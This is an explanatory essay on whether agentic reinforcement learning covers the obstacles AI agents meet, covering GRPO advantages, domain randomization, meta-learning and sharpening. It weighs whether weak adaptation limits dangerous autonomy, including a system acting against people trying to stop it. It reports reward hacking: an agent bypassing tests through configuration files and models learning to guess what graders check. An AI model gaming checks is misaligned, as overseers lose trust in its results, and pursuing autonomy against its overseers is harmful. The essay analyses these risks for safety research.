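# Whether agentic reinforcement learning covers the obstacles AI systems meet in real-world operation

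## How agentic training works and what it means for an obstacle to be covered

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Companies first train the model to predict a very large body of existing writing. Much of the training that follows is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and start-ups that build training environments for the research group Epoch AI, trace the current wave of reinforcement learning to OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI trained on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers.

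*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes a single-response setting in which training starts from a prompt and stops once the model has answered. Agentic reinforcement learning instead lets a model act over many steps in an environment and reinforces the attempts that score well. The model runs a command or clicks a button, sees part of the result, and chooses its next action. Its actions change things outside the text, such as files or database records. Wolfe points out in *Agentic RL* that the same action can have different results on different occasions.

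An environment is the software world a model acts in during training, made up of its tools, its starting state and the rules by which actions change it. A task adds an instruction and a grader. An episode is one attempt at a task, from the starting state until success, failure or a limit on steps or tokens. The harness is the software around the model that passes it observations, carries out its actions and manages its memory. Barber and Denain give some typical examples: a code repository with a bug, where the grader runs the tests; a copy of Airbnb, where the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates; and a copy of Excel, where it must build a pivot table. One copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has just one.

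### One training step

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon's system trains models on coding tasks. Each task comes with a description of a software problem, the code repository at a given point in its history, a set of tests, and an image from which the system can start a container, an isolated workspace with the programs the task needs. Every attempt gets its own container; Wolfe explains that attempts sharing one could disturb each other's files. The model reads code, runs commands and edits files over several turns. When it stops, the trainer extracts the changes, applies them in a separate container and runs the tests there to determine the reward. The trainer leaves out any change to the test-configuration files, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Training reinforces any behavior that earns a reward, even if it passes the tests without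 fixing the problem.

To turn rewards into an update, Amazon's trainer uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and which remains the most common choice. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task with one another. Each attempt receives an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The update makes an attempt's tokens more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The further the advantage is from zero, the larger the update, up to a limit that keeps any one update small.

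Suppose the environment is a copy of an expense-reporting website, and the task is to file a claim for a train ticket. Halfway through, the login expires, and the site discards what the model had entered and shows a sign-in page. The expired login is an obstacle, which means something that stops the current plan from working and that the model has to remove, avoid or wait out. The model makes eight attempts. In seven, it keeps clicking where the form used to be until it runs out of steps. In the other, it signs back in, fills in the form again and submits it. The grader gives that attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0.

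The group mean is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation, which Zhai and Wang (2026), in *Selective Rollout*, take over the attempts in the group, is the square root of 0.125 × 0.875, or about 0.331. So the successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, about +2.65, and each failure has (0 − 0.125) / 0.331, about −0.38. Other mixtures of success and failure give other values:

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
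|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore produces a strong update, but the update does not distinguish useful steps from useless ones. In the basic version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, every token of an attempt receives the same advantage, so the +2.65 applies both to signing in again and to any pointless detour the model took on the way. If the model signed in again and then typed the wrong fare, the attempt would count as a failure, and the update would make signing in again slightly less likely. The model learns to sign in again only over many episodes, because that step goes together with success more often than the detours do.

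### When a group of attempts teaches nothing

The top and bottom rows of the table matter most for whether an obstacle is covered. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update. The same holds if all eight succeed.

Groups in which every attempt gets the same result are common. Zhai and Wang had a small open model attempt 100 household tasks in a text-based simulator, eight times each. Every attempt failed in 25 groups, every attempt succeeded in 14, and results were mixed in 61, so 39% of the groups gave the model nothing to learn from. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) report that this happened with up to 80% of prompts when they trained models to call software tools.

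The two kinds of empty group have opposite implications for coverage. When every attempt succeeds, the model already handles whatever the task contains, and Liu and colleagues found that such tasks usually stayed solved in the next pass through the data. When every attempt fails, the model has met the obstacle, perhaps hundreds of times, without learning anything about how to get past it. Counting the obstacles in a set of environments would therefore overstate what a model learned there.

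The chance that a group contains at least one success depends on the size of the group as well as on the model. If the model succeeds on 2% of attempts, a group of eight contains a success about 15% of the time, a group of 64 about 73% of the time and a group of 128 about 92% of the time. This is consistent with Barber and Denain's interviews, in which several people wanted tasks with a pass rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model can begin to succeed on tasks below that threshold as it improves on others. In an experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), roughly 90% of groups contained no successes at the start of training, and the share fell as the model improved on the rest. But some training methods skip tasks for as long as the model fails every attempt. *DAPO* (2025), for example, filters out every prompt on which the model's attempts all failed or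 all succeeded and draws others until the batch is full.

A group of attempts that all fail gives no training signal under GRPO on final outcomes, but other methods can use such failures. *TRCA* (2026) scores individual steps as well as the outcome, so eight failures can still yield a signal about which steps were better, provided there is a reliable way to judge steps. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the group with one attempt per task and a separate value model that predicts the reward. Developers used this method in training the open model GLM-5.2. If an attempt fails when the value model predicted a better result, training can make the choices in that attempt less likely. But if no attempt ever succeeds, an accurate value model comes to predict failure, the gap between prediction and result closes, and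 there is no successful behaviour to reinforce.

Demonstrations are a more serious exception. Laboratories also train models directly on records of good attempts, and because this training doesn't compare attempts, one good record is enough. A person can therefore show a model how to get past an obstacle that it never overcomes by itself. The survey *Terminal Agents* (2026) adds that the failed installations, version conflicts and dead-end repairs in such records show how to recover from errors more directly than the final successful commands do. A model has also read a great deal about expired logins before any of this training begins. The condition therefore applies only to reinforcement learning on outcomes, where a model learns from an obstacle only if it meets the obstacle and sometimes, but not always, overcomes it.

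A model may not even meet some obstacles in training, because trainers remove them on purpose. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit of early attempts in which roughly 16% contained at least one failure caused by the training infrastructure rather than the model. The developers treated these failures as noise and worked to fix their causes. In *ClawGym II* (2026), the training software discards attempts that run into explicit infrastructure failures such as HTTP errors (error replies from a web server). Amazon's system blocks outgoing network traffic from its coding containers, so a model there never has to deal with a live outside server. These choices are sensible, because a reward that depends on a crashed container doesn't measure how well the model did. But containers crash and servers return errors in ordinary operation too, and a model can't learn to handle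 these failures from attempts that were discarded.

### Same instance, same kind, same structure

People on all sides describe obstacles as "in distribution" or "out of distribution." The training distribution is the range of situations a model met in training, weighted by how often it met them. That definition leaves open how alike two situations must be to count as the same. Suppose the model has learned to sign in again on the expense site, and a hospital then uses it in a scheduling program where the login also expires. Whether that obstacle was in the training distribution depends on whether the two expired logins count as the same situation.

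If an obstacle counts as covered only when the same instance appears in both training and real operation, agentic training does not cover the obstacles AI systems meet, except where the training environment closely copies a product that people use. The same instance would be, for example, the same site with the same sign-in page, which a model could get past by repeating a memorised series of clicks.

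If training on the same kind of obstacle is enough, then this obstacle is covered, since both are expired logins. But the similarity may be hard for the model to notice during the task. The expense site showed a sign-in page, while the scheduling program might keep showing the calendar and silently drop every change the model makes. To benefit from its training, the model has to recognise an expired login from a symptom it has not seen before.

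On the loosest reading, an obstacle is covered if training included one with the same underlying structure. An expired login, an expired security certificate and a rented server whose lease has run out are all cases of access that lapses with time and needs renewing. They look almost nothing alike on screen, but a model trained on one could learn to suspect a lapsed permission when something that worked an hour ago stops working and the request has not changed.

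Research papers adopt different readings. *DeepSeekMath* calls two mathematics benchmarks "in-domain" because the training questions were related to them, which makes the questions the same in kind at most. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) separates new tasks in a familiar environment from unseen environments, which differ in background knowledge, in what the model observes and in the actions it can take. It reports much larger gains in the familiar environments. The hospital's program is an unseen environment in this sense, even though the obstacle in it is of a familiar kind.

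Coverage is the share of obstacles met in operation whose kind the model also met in training. The remaining share is the missing mass, the probability that the next obstacle is of a kind the model did not meet in training. Both numbers depend on how broadly one defines the kinds. Coverage will be low if the kinds are as narrow as "expired login on this site". If they are as broad as "something in the software stopped working", coverage approaches 100% but no longer predicts whether the model will cope. That then depends on transfer, which is improvement in one environment caused by training in others. A claim of high coverage is therefore worth little without evidence that training on some obstacles of a kind helps with the rest.

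### From coverage to danger

Coverage bears on safety because of one particular source of reassurance. Adaptation on the spot, which many researchers call fluid intelligence, is the ability to work out unfamiliar rules or causes from a few observations during the task. Abstraction benchmarks such as ARC-AGI-3 aim to measure it with puzzles or games unlike anything in training. If a model is weak at this, one might expect it to get stuck sooner or later when it acts alone, and so to fall short of dangerous autonomy, the ability to carry through a seriously harmful course of action without human help. The argument against that reassurance runs as follows:

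1. Agentic training covers most of the obstacles that AI systems meet in real-world operation.
2. A system pursuing a seriously harmful course of action would meet mostly obstacles of those same kinds.
3. A system needs little adaptation on the spot to get past obstacles that its training covered.
4. Therefore, weakness at adaptation on the spot offers little protection against dangerous autonomy.

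The conclusion depends heavily on what share of obstacles "most" means. At 99% coverage, a run that meets 200 obstacles will on average meet two of an unfamiliar kind, and one is enough to end the run if the system can neither solve it nor find a way round it. The conclusion therefore needs either very high coverage or some reason to think that unfamiliar obstacles seldom end a run.

There are three views on this argument. The first is that with enough training environments, nearly every obstacle that matters will be of a kind the model has already met, so it will have little to adapt to. The second is that coverage matters less, because varied training teaches a general troubleshooting routine (read the error, form a guess, test it, try another route, check the result) that also works on unfamiliar kinds of obstacles. The third view, which opposes both, is that a system operating autonomously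 for a long time, especially against people trying to stop it, will eventually meet obstacles whose rules it can't discover with any routine it has learned, and will fail there if it can't adapt on the spot.

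## The view that enough training environments make most obstacles familiar

One of the clearest statements of the coverage view comes from a disagreement over why AI models have improved. Beren (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, credits much of the improvement to better training data, including near-exact copies of sites such as Airbnb and Amazon and many records of people using them. Beren finds this discouraging because it resembles the era of expert systems, when companies paid specialists to turn their reasoning into code. Beren argues that if models need so much custom practice, they lack the core learning ability a general intelligence must have, and that building an environment for every task would be slow and hugely expensive.

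A commenter in the LessWrong thread *most algorithmic progress is data progress* calls this reasonable and then sets out the opposite hypothesis. AI companies, on this account, run a pipeline:

1. They identify economically valuable skills that their models lack.
2. They build environments and collect data to train those skills.
3. They add these to the next big training run, so that the next models have the skills, and start again.

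The commenter describes this as "the sort of economic engine that could just keep churning" until it has transformed almost everything. It might automate most jobs within a decade or so, even if no model ever learns as efficiently as a person. The commenter therefore accepts Beren's point about learning but denies that it matters much.

The commenter gives two further reasons to expect the pipeline to speed up. First, models already carry some skills over to tasks they never trained on, as when Anthropic's Claude got better at the video game Pokémon. Each new skill may therefore need less training than the last, until a few examples are enough, a point the commenter calls "escape velocity". Second, models speed up coding, and building environments is largely coding, so models are starting to automate the pipeline. The commenter doesn't claim to know which hypothesis is right, and asks for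 numbers that nobody in the thread supplies, such as the cost of training models for every major job the way they are now trained for mathematics and coding.

A made-up example shows why the first of those claims matters. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of obstacle, and that the second most common turns up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Environments for the 100 most common kinds would then cover 53% of the obstacles a model meets, and environments for the top 1,000 would cover 76%. Reaching 99% would take environments for about 9,070 kinds. A pipeline that starts with the common kinds would therefore cover most obstacles quickly but approach 99% very slowly, unless practice on common kinds also helps with rare ones or the cost of an environment falls close to zero.

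Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, expect training on a wide variety of environments to help models handle unfamiliar obstacles. Their company, Mechanize, builds training environments, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They concede that reinforcement learning on a few narrow environments produces brittle models. But they point out that language models were also narrow until OpenAI trained GPT-3 on an enormous and varied body of text, which enabled it to pick up new tasks from a few examples. They predict that reinforcement learning across thousands of varied environments will produce a similar ability.

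Barnett and colleagues base their estimate of the scale needed on DeepSeek-R1, a model trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, those problems would take a person about six years of continuous work. A leading model's pretraining (the first stage, on existing text) uses about a thousand times as much computation as R1's reinforcement learning did. Reinforcement learning on that scale would need about 6,000 years' worth of tasks, which they round to 10,000.

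To get enough tasks, Barnett and colleagues propose replication training, in which a model rebuilds existing software from a detailed specification and a grader checks whether the copy behaves exactly like the original. Such tasks would reward a model for noticing its own earlier mistakes and persisting when something goes wrong, which is close to what handling an obstacle means. But they don't expect this to be enough for full automation. They doubt that even an excellent coder trained this way would be good at management or at planning outside software.

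### The precedent from robotics

Robotics researchers met a version of this problem years ago. Practice on a real robot is slow and wears out the hardware. Practice in a simulator avoids both problems, but no simulator matches reality exactly, and a controller that works in simulation often fails on the robot. One remedy is to make the simulator more accurate. Another is domain randomization, in which researchers vary the simulator so widely that "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation", as Tobin, Fong and colleagues wrote in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017). *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017) traces the idea to a 1997 proposal by Jakobi to completely randomize the aspects of a simulator that have no basis in reality and slightly randomize those that do.

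Tobin and colleagues trained neural networks in simulation to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. For each training image, the simulator changed the positions of the objects, the lighting, the camera angle and the number of irrelevant objects on the table. It also gave every surface a random flat colour, gradient or checker pattern, so the scenes looked nothing like a real room. On real webcam images, the detectors' average error was about 1.5 cm. A robot using two of these detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts, some in heavy clutter.

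Two years later OpenAI used the idea on a much harder problem. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, trained a neural network to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robot hand. An ordinary solving program chose the moves, and the network had to carry them out without dropping the cube. It learned by reinforcement learning in simulation alone, over the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The team called its method automatic domain randomization:

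1. Training starts in a single simulated world, set to match measurements from the real hand.
2. Each property that can vary, such as friction or the size of the cube, has a lower and an upper limit. The two limits start out equal. In each episode the simulator draws a value between them.
3. In some episodes the software holds one property at one of its limits and records how well the network does.
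4. After enough of these episodes, the software moves that limit outward if the average result is above one threshold, and inward if it is below another.

By the end of training, gravity in the simulator ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the Earth's is 9.8), and the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 cm. Widening the ranges gradually helps because a network that fails in every environment has little to learn from, as happens under GRPO when every attempt in a group fails. When Akkaya and colleagues trained networks on fixed ranges from the start, wider ranges made training take longer.

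They then gave each network ten trials on the real hand. A full scramble needed 43 successful moves, made up of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. Scrambling a solved cube is as hard for the hand as solving a scrambled one, so they counted a full scramble as a solution.

| Training | Average successful moves | Trials reaching half a scramble | Trials reaching a full scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
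| Ranges set by hand, about two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, about two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | 17.8 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| Same network, cameras only | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best network solved the cube in two of ten trials when sensors inside the cube reported the angles of its faces, and in none when it used cameras alone.

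The best networks also trained for longer and on more computers, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from variety. A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, gives a fairer comparison. Akkaya and colleagues trained two networks for the same time with the same settings, one on ranges set by hand and one on automatic ranges. In simulation they scored about the same, averaging 42.5 and 40.5 successes in a row out of a possible 50. On the real hand, the network trained on hand-set ranges averaged 2.7 and the one trained on automatic ranges averaged 13.3. The team had not retuned the hand-set ranges after modifying the robot, which partly explains the gap, but the automatic method is meant to reduce the need for retuning. An older network from the same group averaged 18.8 on the robot before the modifications and 4.0 after them.

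The team also interfered with the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied fingers together, threw a blanket over it, and poked the cube with a pen and a plush giraffe. None of this had been part of training, and in each case the hand still completed several turns and flips. They didn't count the successes, so the tests don't show how reliably the hand handled the interference.

The simplest form of the coverage view does not easily explain how the hand coped, because the network had a memory and improved during each trial. In simulation, its first flip of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds. When the researchers disabled a random joint partway through, failures rose sharply and then declined as the network adjusted, though it never did as well as a network with a working hand. Within seconds, a second, small network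 could also use the first network's memory to judge whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, with over 80% accuracy.

The network had therefore learned to identify which world it was in, rather than just recall a stored response for each one. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that this happens when the range of worlds is too large to memorise. If they are right, training on a wide range of worlds can produce some adaptation on the spot, and this precedent supports the view more strongly than memorised responses would. But the network only had to identify the physics of one familiar task, and never had to discover a new goal or a new kind of action.

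### What a model has read before it practises

Unlike the robot hand, which started from nothing, a language model starts with years of other people's troubleshooting. This is the coverage view's best reason for expecting software to be easier than robotics. Suppose a web server won't start because another program is already using its network port. Manuals describe the error, bug reports quote it, and forum threads explain how to find and stop the other program. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the same point about AI research, arguing that today's models understand the Transformer, the design behind most language models, from millions of blog posts, tutorials, forum answers and codebases rather than from the paper that introduced it.

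To carry out a repair it has read about, a model still has to think of looking in the log, pick the relevant line out of several hundred, and avoid stopping a program that somebody needs. Reinforcement learning can turn the description into a skill, provided the model sometimes succeeds to begin with. Beren argues that pretraining now supplies those first successes, and that this is part of why reinforcement learning on language models began to work. A simple calculation supports this explanation. If a model that hasn't read about an obstacle would get past it once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 attempts would contain a success less than 1% of the time. Once reading has raised the success rate to a few per cent, reinforcement learning can raise it further.

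Training on written material also leaves gaps. People publish finished work more often than the steps that led to it. Forethought gives the example of a dataset of completed Excel financial models with no record of how anyone built them. A company's internal software may have no public manual. Little has been written about new tools, and current models need many varied examples to master a concept. Forethought expects AI systems that invent new research methods to run into this problem, since nobody will have written about those methods yet. An AI system working with widely used software would run into it much less.

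### Variation that nobody thought of

The usual objection to the robotics precedent is that randomization covers only what a designer decided to vary. Tobin and colleagues tested something very close to this by training a detector as before but leaving the irrelevant objects out of the training images. Its error on real images of a single object barely changed, from 1.3 to 1.5 cm, but when other objects were on the table, the error rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Variation in lighting, texture and position didn't make up for the missing objects.

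In another, more encouraging test, they trained a detector to find a can of Spam among plain geometric shapes, then surrounded the can with other groceries the detector had never seen. The robot picked up the can in nine of ten trials. The training had to include some clutter, but not the same objects used in the test. This fits the middle reading of coverage, on which practice with some obstacles of a kind prepares a model for others of that kind.

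Akkaya and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't randomize an effect that the simulator doesn't model. As a partial remedy, they added disturbances that nobody had designed one by one. Small neural networks, given new random weights every episode, altered the hand's movements and pushed the cube. In simulated tests, this worked better than using an opponent trained to disrupt the task. It widened the range of forces the hand encountered, but every disturbance was still a force or an altered movement.

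The objection is harder to answer for software. A program can vary friction because friction is a number, but a rule such as "a second employee must approve any payment over $500" is not a point on a scale, and varying page layout or loading time will not produce it. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, though they remain optimistic about scale. They argue that adding more tasks and recorded attempts under fixed rules leaves agents brittle when an interface or its behaviour changes, and that developers should widen the set of rules.

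People can't write enough rule sets by hand, so defenders of the coverage view now point to models that write environments. *ScaleEnv* (2026) describes a system that creates software tools and databases from scratch, tests them, and assembles them into tasks with a known solution. Models trained in these environments did significantly better on tasks they had never seen, and a wider variety of environments helped more than extra tasks in the same ones. Other systems break working environments. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes CLI-Gym, in which AI agents deliberately break command-line environments to produce examples of errors. This approach is particularly useful for training on obstacles. If a generator corrupts a working web server's configuration, for example, the check that the server used to pass can grade the repair.

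Some systems implement the loop that the LessWrong commenter described. The overview *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* describes one called Agent-World. After each round of training, an agent ranks the environments where the model did worst, the system writes new tasks aimed at those weaknesses, and training resumes. Results improved with each round.

Automatic generation answers part of the objection. A model can propose far more kinds of fault than a team of engineers could list, and it can draw on real code and real websites. Generation also makes each environment cheaper to build, which matters most for covering the many rare obstacles. But it has limits that more computing power alone won't remove. The generator still has to invent each fault or find it somewhere, and a model that learned about software from public text will tend to invent the faults described there. *Environment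 Scaling for Agentic RL* warns that generated tasks can be caricatures of real ones, and reports that in two systems the benefit of adding environments rose steeply at first and then leveled off.

Task filtering is a more serious limit. Many generated tasks are broken, so developers keep only those that some strong model can solve. Endless Terminals, a system that generates command-line tasks, gives a leading model 16 attempts at each task and discards any it never solves, which removes about half of those that run at all. Some of the discarded tasks are impossible, but others may be too hard for the model, and the filter can't distinguish them. The remaining obstacles are therefore ones that an existing model can already overcome at least occasionally. A stronger model can recover some of the discarded tasks in a later round, so the limit on difficulty rises with the ability of the best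 model available, not with the number of environments.

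## The view that training teaches a general way of troubleshooting

On the troubleshooting view, agentic training teaches a model a routine that works on most obstacles, so the model doesn't need to have met every kind in training. If so, it matters much less that the many rare obstacles are so hard to cover in full.

### Two failed installations

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, give a real example of an ordinary failure. They let models use an isolated Linux computer with Python and a few scientific libraries. One task asked for the properties of molecules and gave only their chemical names. The model installed RDKit, a chemistry toolkit, but Python couldn't load it because of a version conflict with NumPy, a library for numerical work. The routine applies to this failure as follows:

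1. Read the error. It points to NumPy, so the download and the network are probably fine.
2. Form a guess. Perhaps the developers of this RDKit package built it for an older NumPy.
3. Test the guess. Install the older NumPy in a separate workspace and load RDKit there.
4. If that fails, try another route. Look for a different tool that does the same job.
5. Check the result. Convert a compound whose structure is already known and compare.

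The model in the example instead installed Java and then OPSIN, a program that turns chemical names into structures, and used it to get a structure. The troubleshooting routine is enough here because public manuals and forums contain every idea the model needs.

Suppose a company runs its own package server, which has no public manual. The model requests a package, and the server marks the request as pending and shows a counter reading "1/2". An hour later the request has disappeared. To guard against tampered packages, the server releases a version only after two different employees have requested it within the same hour, but this rule isn't written anywhere the model can read.

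The routine still helps the model make some progress. The model can rule out a network fault, since the server answered. It can repeat the request, which leaves the counter at 1, or ask for a different version, which starts a new counter at 1. It can guess that an automatic scan has to finish, wait, and watch the request expire. These guesses are sensible but wrong. The model needs to realize that the server is counting the people who request each version. After that, the routine is enough again. The model can ask a colleague to request the same version, see whether the counter reaches 2, install the package and check that it loads.

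A model might also find the rule by changing one thing after another, but only if it thinks of changing the account while keeping the version the same. It has to get that idea from somewhere else, because the routine only covers how to test a guess.

### Why rewarding results could teach the routine

The model can learn the troubleshooting routine without anyone writing it down. GRPO reinforces every step of a successful attempt, so within a single task, it reinforces reading the error and installing a particular version of NumPy equally. Over thousands of tasks, it reinforces reading the error far more often, because that helps in nearly all of them, while that version of NumPy helps in only a handful.

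Suppose a model succeeds on 20% of its attempts at each of 1,000 tasks. A habit of reading error messages raises this to 40% on every task, while one memorised fix raises it to 100% on a single task. The habit adds 20 percentage points to the average success rate and the fix adds 0.08, so the habit raises the average 250 times as much.

However, a large network can learn both the habit of troubleshooting and thousands of memorised fixes, and a model that recognises a task does not need to investigate it. The argument is therefore strongest when the tasks are too numerous and varied to memorise. Training tasks also share features that real work lacks. Developers usually discard tasks that no model can solve, so persistence is rewarded more often than it should be, and a model may not learn when to stop and report a problem. Every training task also has a grader, so guessing what the grader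 checks is rewarded across thousands of tasks.

Cheng and colleagues' own training experiment offers this view some support. They used outcome rewards to train a small model to answer general questions about documents that it had to find among the files on its computer. None of the questions was about mathematics or broken software. After training, the model's mathematics score with the computer available rose from 32.5% to 53.3%. Training on the same questions without a computer to explore raised it only to 33.1%. The trained model also used about 7 steps per task instead of 24, and phrases such as "let's verify" nearly doubled in its written reasoning, though a model can write such a phrase without checking anything. But when they trained the model on software repair instead, which is closer to troubleshooting, its mathematics score rose only to 36.5% and its physics score fell from 25.6%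 to 21.2%.

A general troubleshooting routine would matter most if long runs are largely made up of short tasks. In *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (Interconnects), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert infers something like this from OpenAI's description of Deep Research, a product that browses the web and writes reports. He thinks reinforcement learning made the model more robust at the individual tasks within a long run, and that OpenAI got the long run by prompting the model and letting it continue. Lambert doesn't argue for the troubleshooting view, and he doubts that current methods will extend easily to training on tasks that take days.

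### Learning how to learn

Research on meta-learning, or learning how to learn, explains more exactly how a model with fixed weights could contain a procedure for finding things out. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016) trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on many environments. The network made several attempts at each environment and kept its memory between them. Only the memory changed within an environment, while training changed the weights slowly over many environments. Wang and colleagues published the same basic design that year.

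The trainer adds up the reward over all attempts at an environment, so the network does best by using early attempts to gather information and later ones to exploit it. If the task is to reach an object hidden in a building, a good policy searches on the first attempt and walks straight to the object on the second. Nobody programs this strategy; according to the survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the need to explore is implicit in the goal of maximising reward over several attempts. Duan and colleagues found that the trained network performed nearly as well on new problems as human-designed algorithms with proofs of optimality.

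The text of the episode so far serves as a memory for a language model. An error message it reads at step 12 can change its guess at step 13 without changing its weights. If training includes enough environments where the model has to find something out before it can succeed, the weights may come to encode a way of finding things out. But whatever the model discovers this way is lost once the text is gone, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers a crucial limitation.

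*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes DeepMind's large-scale test of the idea with an agent called AdA. AdA, which was not a language model, moved around simulated 3D rooms, saw them through a first-person camera, and had to get objects into a particular arrangement. Each task had its own rules for what happened when objects met. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might both vanish and leave a purple cube. In some tasks the rules were hidden, so AdA had to discover them by experiment. It had one to six attempts at each training task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds, and kept its memory from one attempt to the next.

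The team drew the training tasks from a pool of 25 billion and concentrated on those at the edge of AdA's ability. It then froze AdA's weights and tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator. On over 80% of them, AdA's score rose with more attempts. On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players did, although the players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. In one of these tasks, AdA tried combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then collected the right objects more efficiently in later attempts.

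Agents trained on the more varied pool of 25 billion tasks outscored agents of the same size trained on 200 million, especially on the tasks where scores were lowest. Training was slow, however. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) reports that a single AdA training run took five weeks.

AdA shows that training can produce a learning procedure that works on rules the agent has never met. But all the hidden rules had the same form: when certain objects met, they vanished and left others behind. AdA therefore had to discover which rule applied, but not what kinds of rules were possible. It also failed one of the hand-designed tasks that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. That situation was extremely rare in AdA's training.

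In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a small language model. The model had up to three attempts at each task, and after each failure it wrote a note on what had gone wrong and what to try next. Training gave early attempts partial credit for later success. For comparison, they trained the same model with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved in three environments: a box-pushing puzzle, Minesweeper and a simulated online shop.

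| Environment | Ordinary training, first attempt | Ordinary training, within three | Meta-learning, first attempt | Meta-learning, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box-pushing puzzle | 41.6 | 44.1 | 42.4 | 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Online shop | 73.4 | 75.2 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

The model with ordinary training barely improved on its second and third attempts. The model trained across attempts did worse at first in two of the three environments, but its failures helped it succeed later. Much agentic training rewards success on the first attempt, so it may not teach the general troubleshooting that this view expects.

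Jiang and colleagues also trained models on four types of household chore in a text simulator and tested them on two others. Models trained with meta-learning scored 81.0% and 50.2% on the new types, against 58.1% and 36.0% for those trained the ordinary way. But the new chores took place in the same simulator, so the kinds of action available were already familiar from training. The method also returns the model to the same starting state after every failure, which real work often doesn't allow. A sent email, for example, can't be unsent. *MAGE* (2026) extends the approach to games against opponents, but the opponent stays the same throughout a series of attempts, unlike a defender who changes tactics.

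### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or only sharpens them

One objection is that reinforcement learning may not teach models anything they couldn't already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and visual problems. Their measure was pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt, the expected value is:

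pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models on a single attempt, but the original models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts on one mathematics benchmark, a model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems before reinforcement learning than after it. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly makes a model more likely to produce good answers that it could already produce occasionally, which researchers call sharpening.

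Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a model solves each of two problems on 2% of attempts, so its average pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 99.4%. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% but pass@256 falls to 50%.

Sharpening alone could still make an agent far more capable in practice. An agent working by itself seldom gets 256 attempts, or a grader to pick out the one that succeeded. An agent with one chance at each of 50 obstacles gets past all of them about 0.5% of the time if it is 90% reliable on each, and about 60% of the time if it is 99% reliable. The objection is stronger against the claim that the routine helps with obstacles for which the original model never had the right idea.

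Later experiments suggest that training can sometimes add abilities. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note that if a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256, the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can't raise the figure, but can make the model's answers less varied and leave it unable to solve other problems. They tracked problems that the original model had failed 256 times. Some became solvable during training, but the model stopped being able to solve a larger number of others, so the gains didn't show in the total. When they trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, penalising each wrong answer, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. But 256 failures don't prove that a model lacks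 an ability. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has about a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

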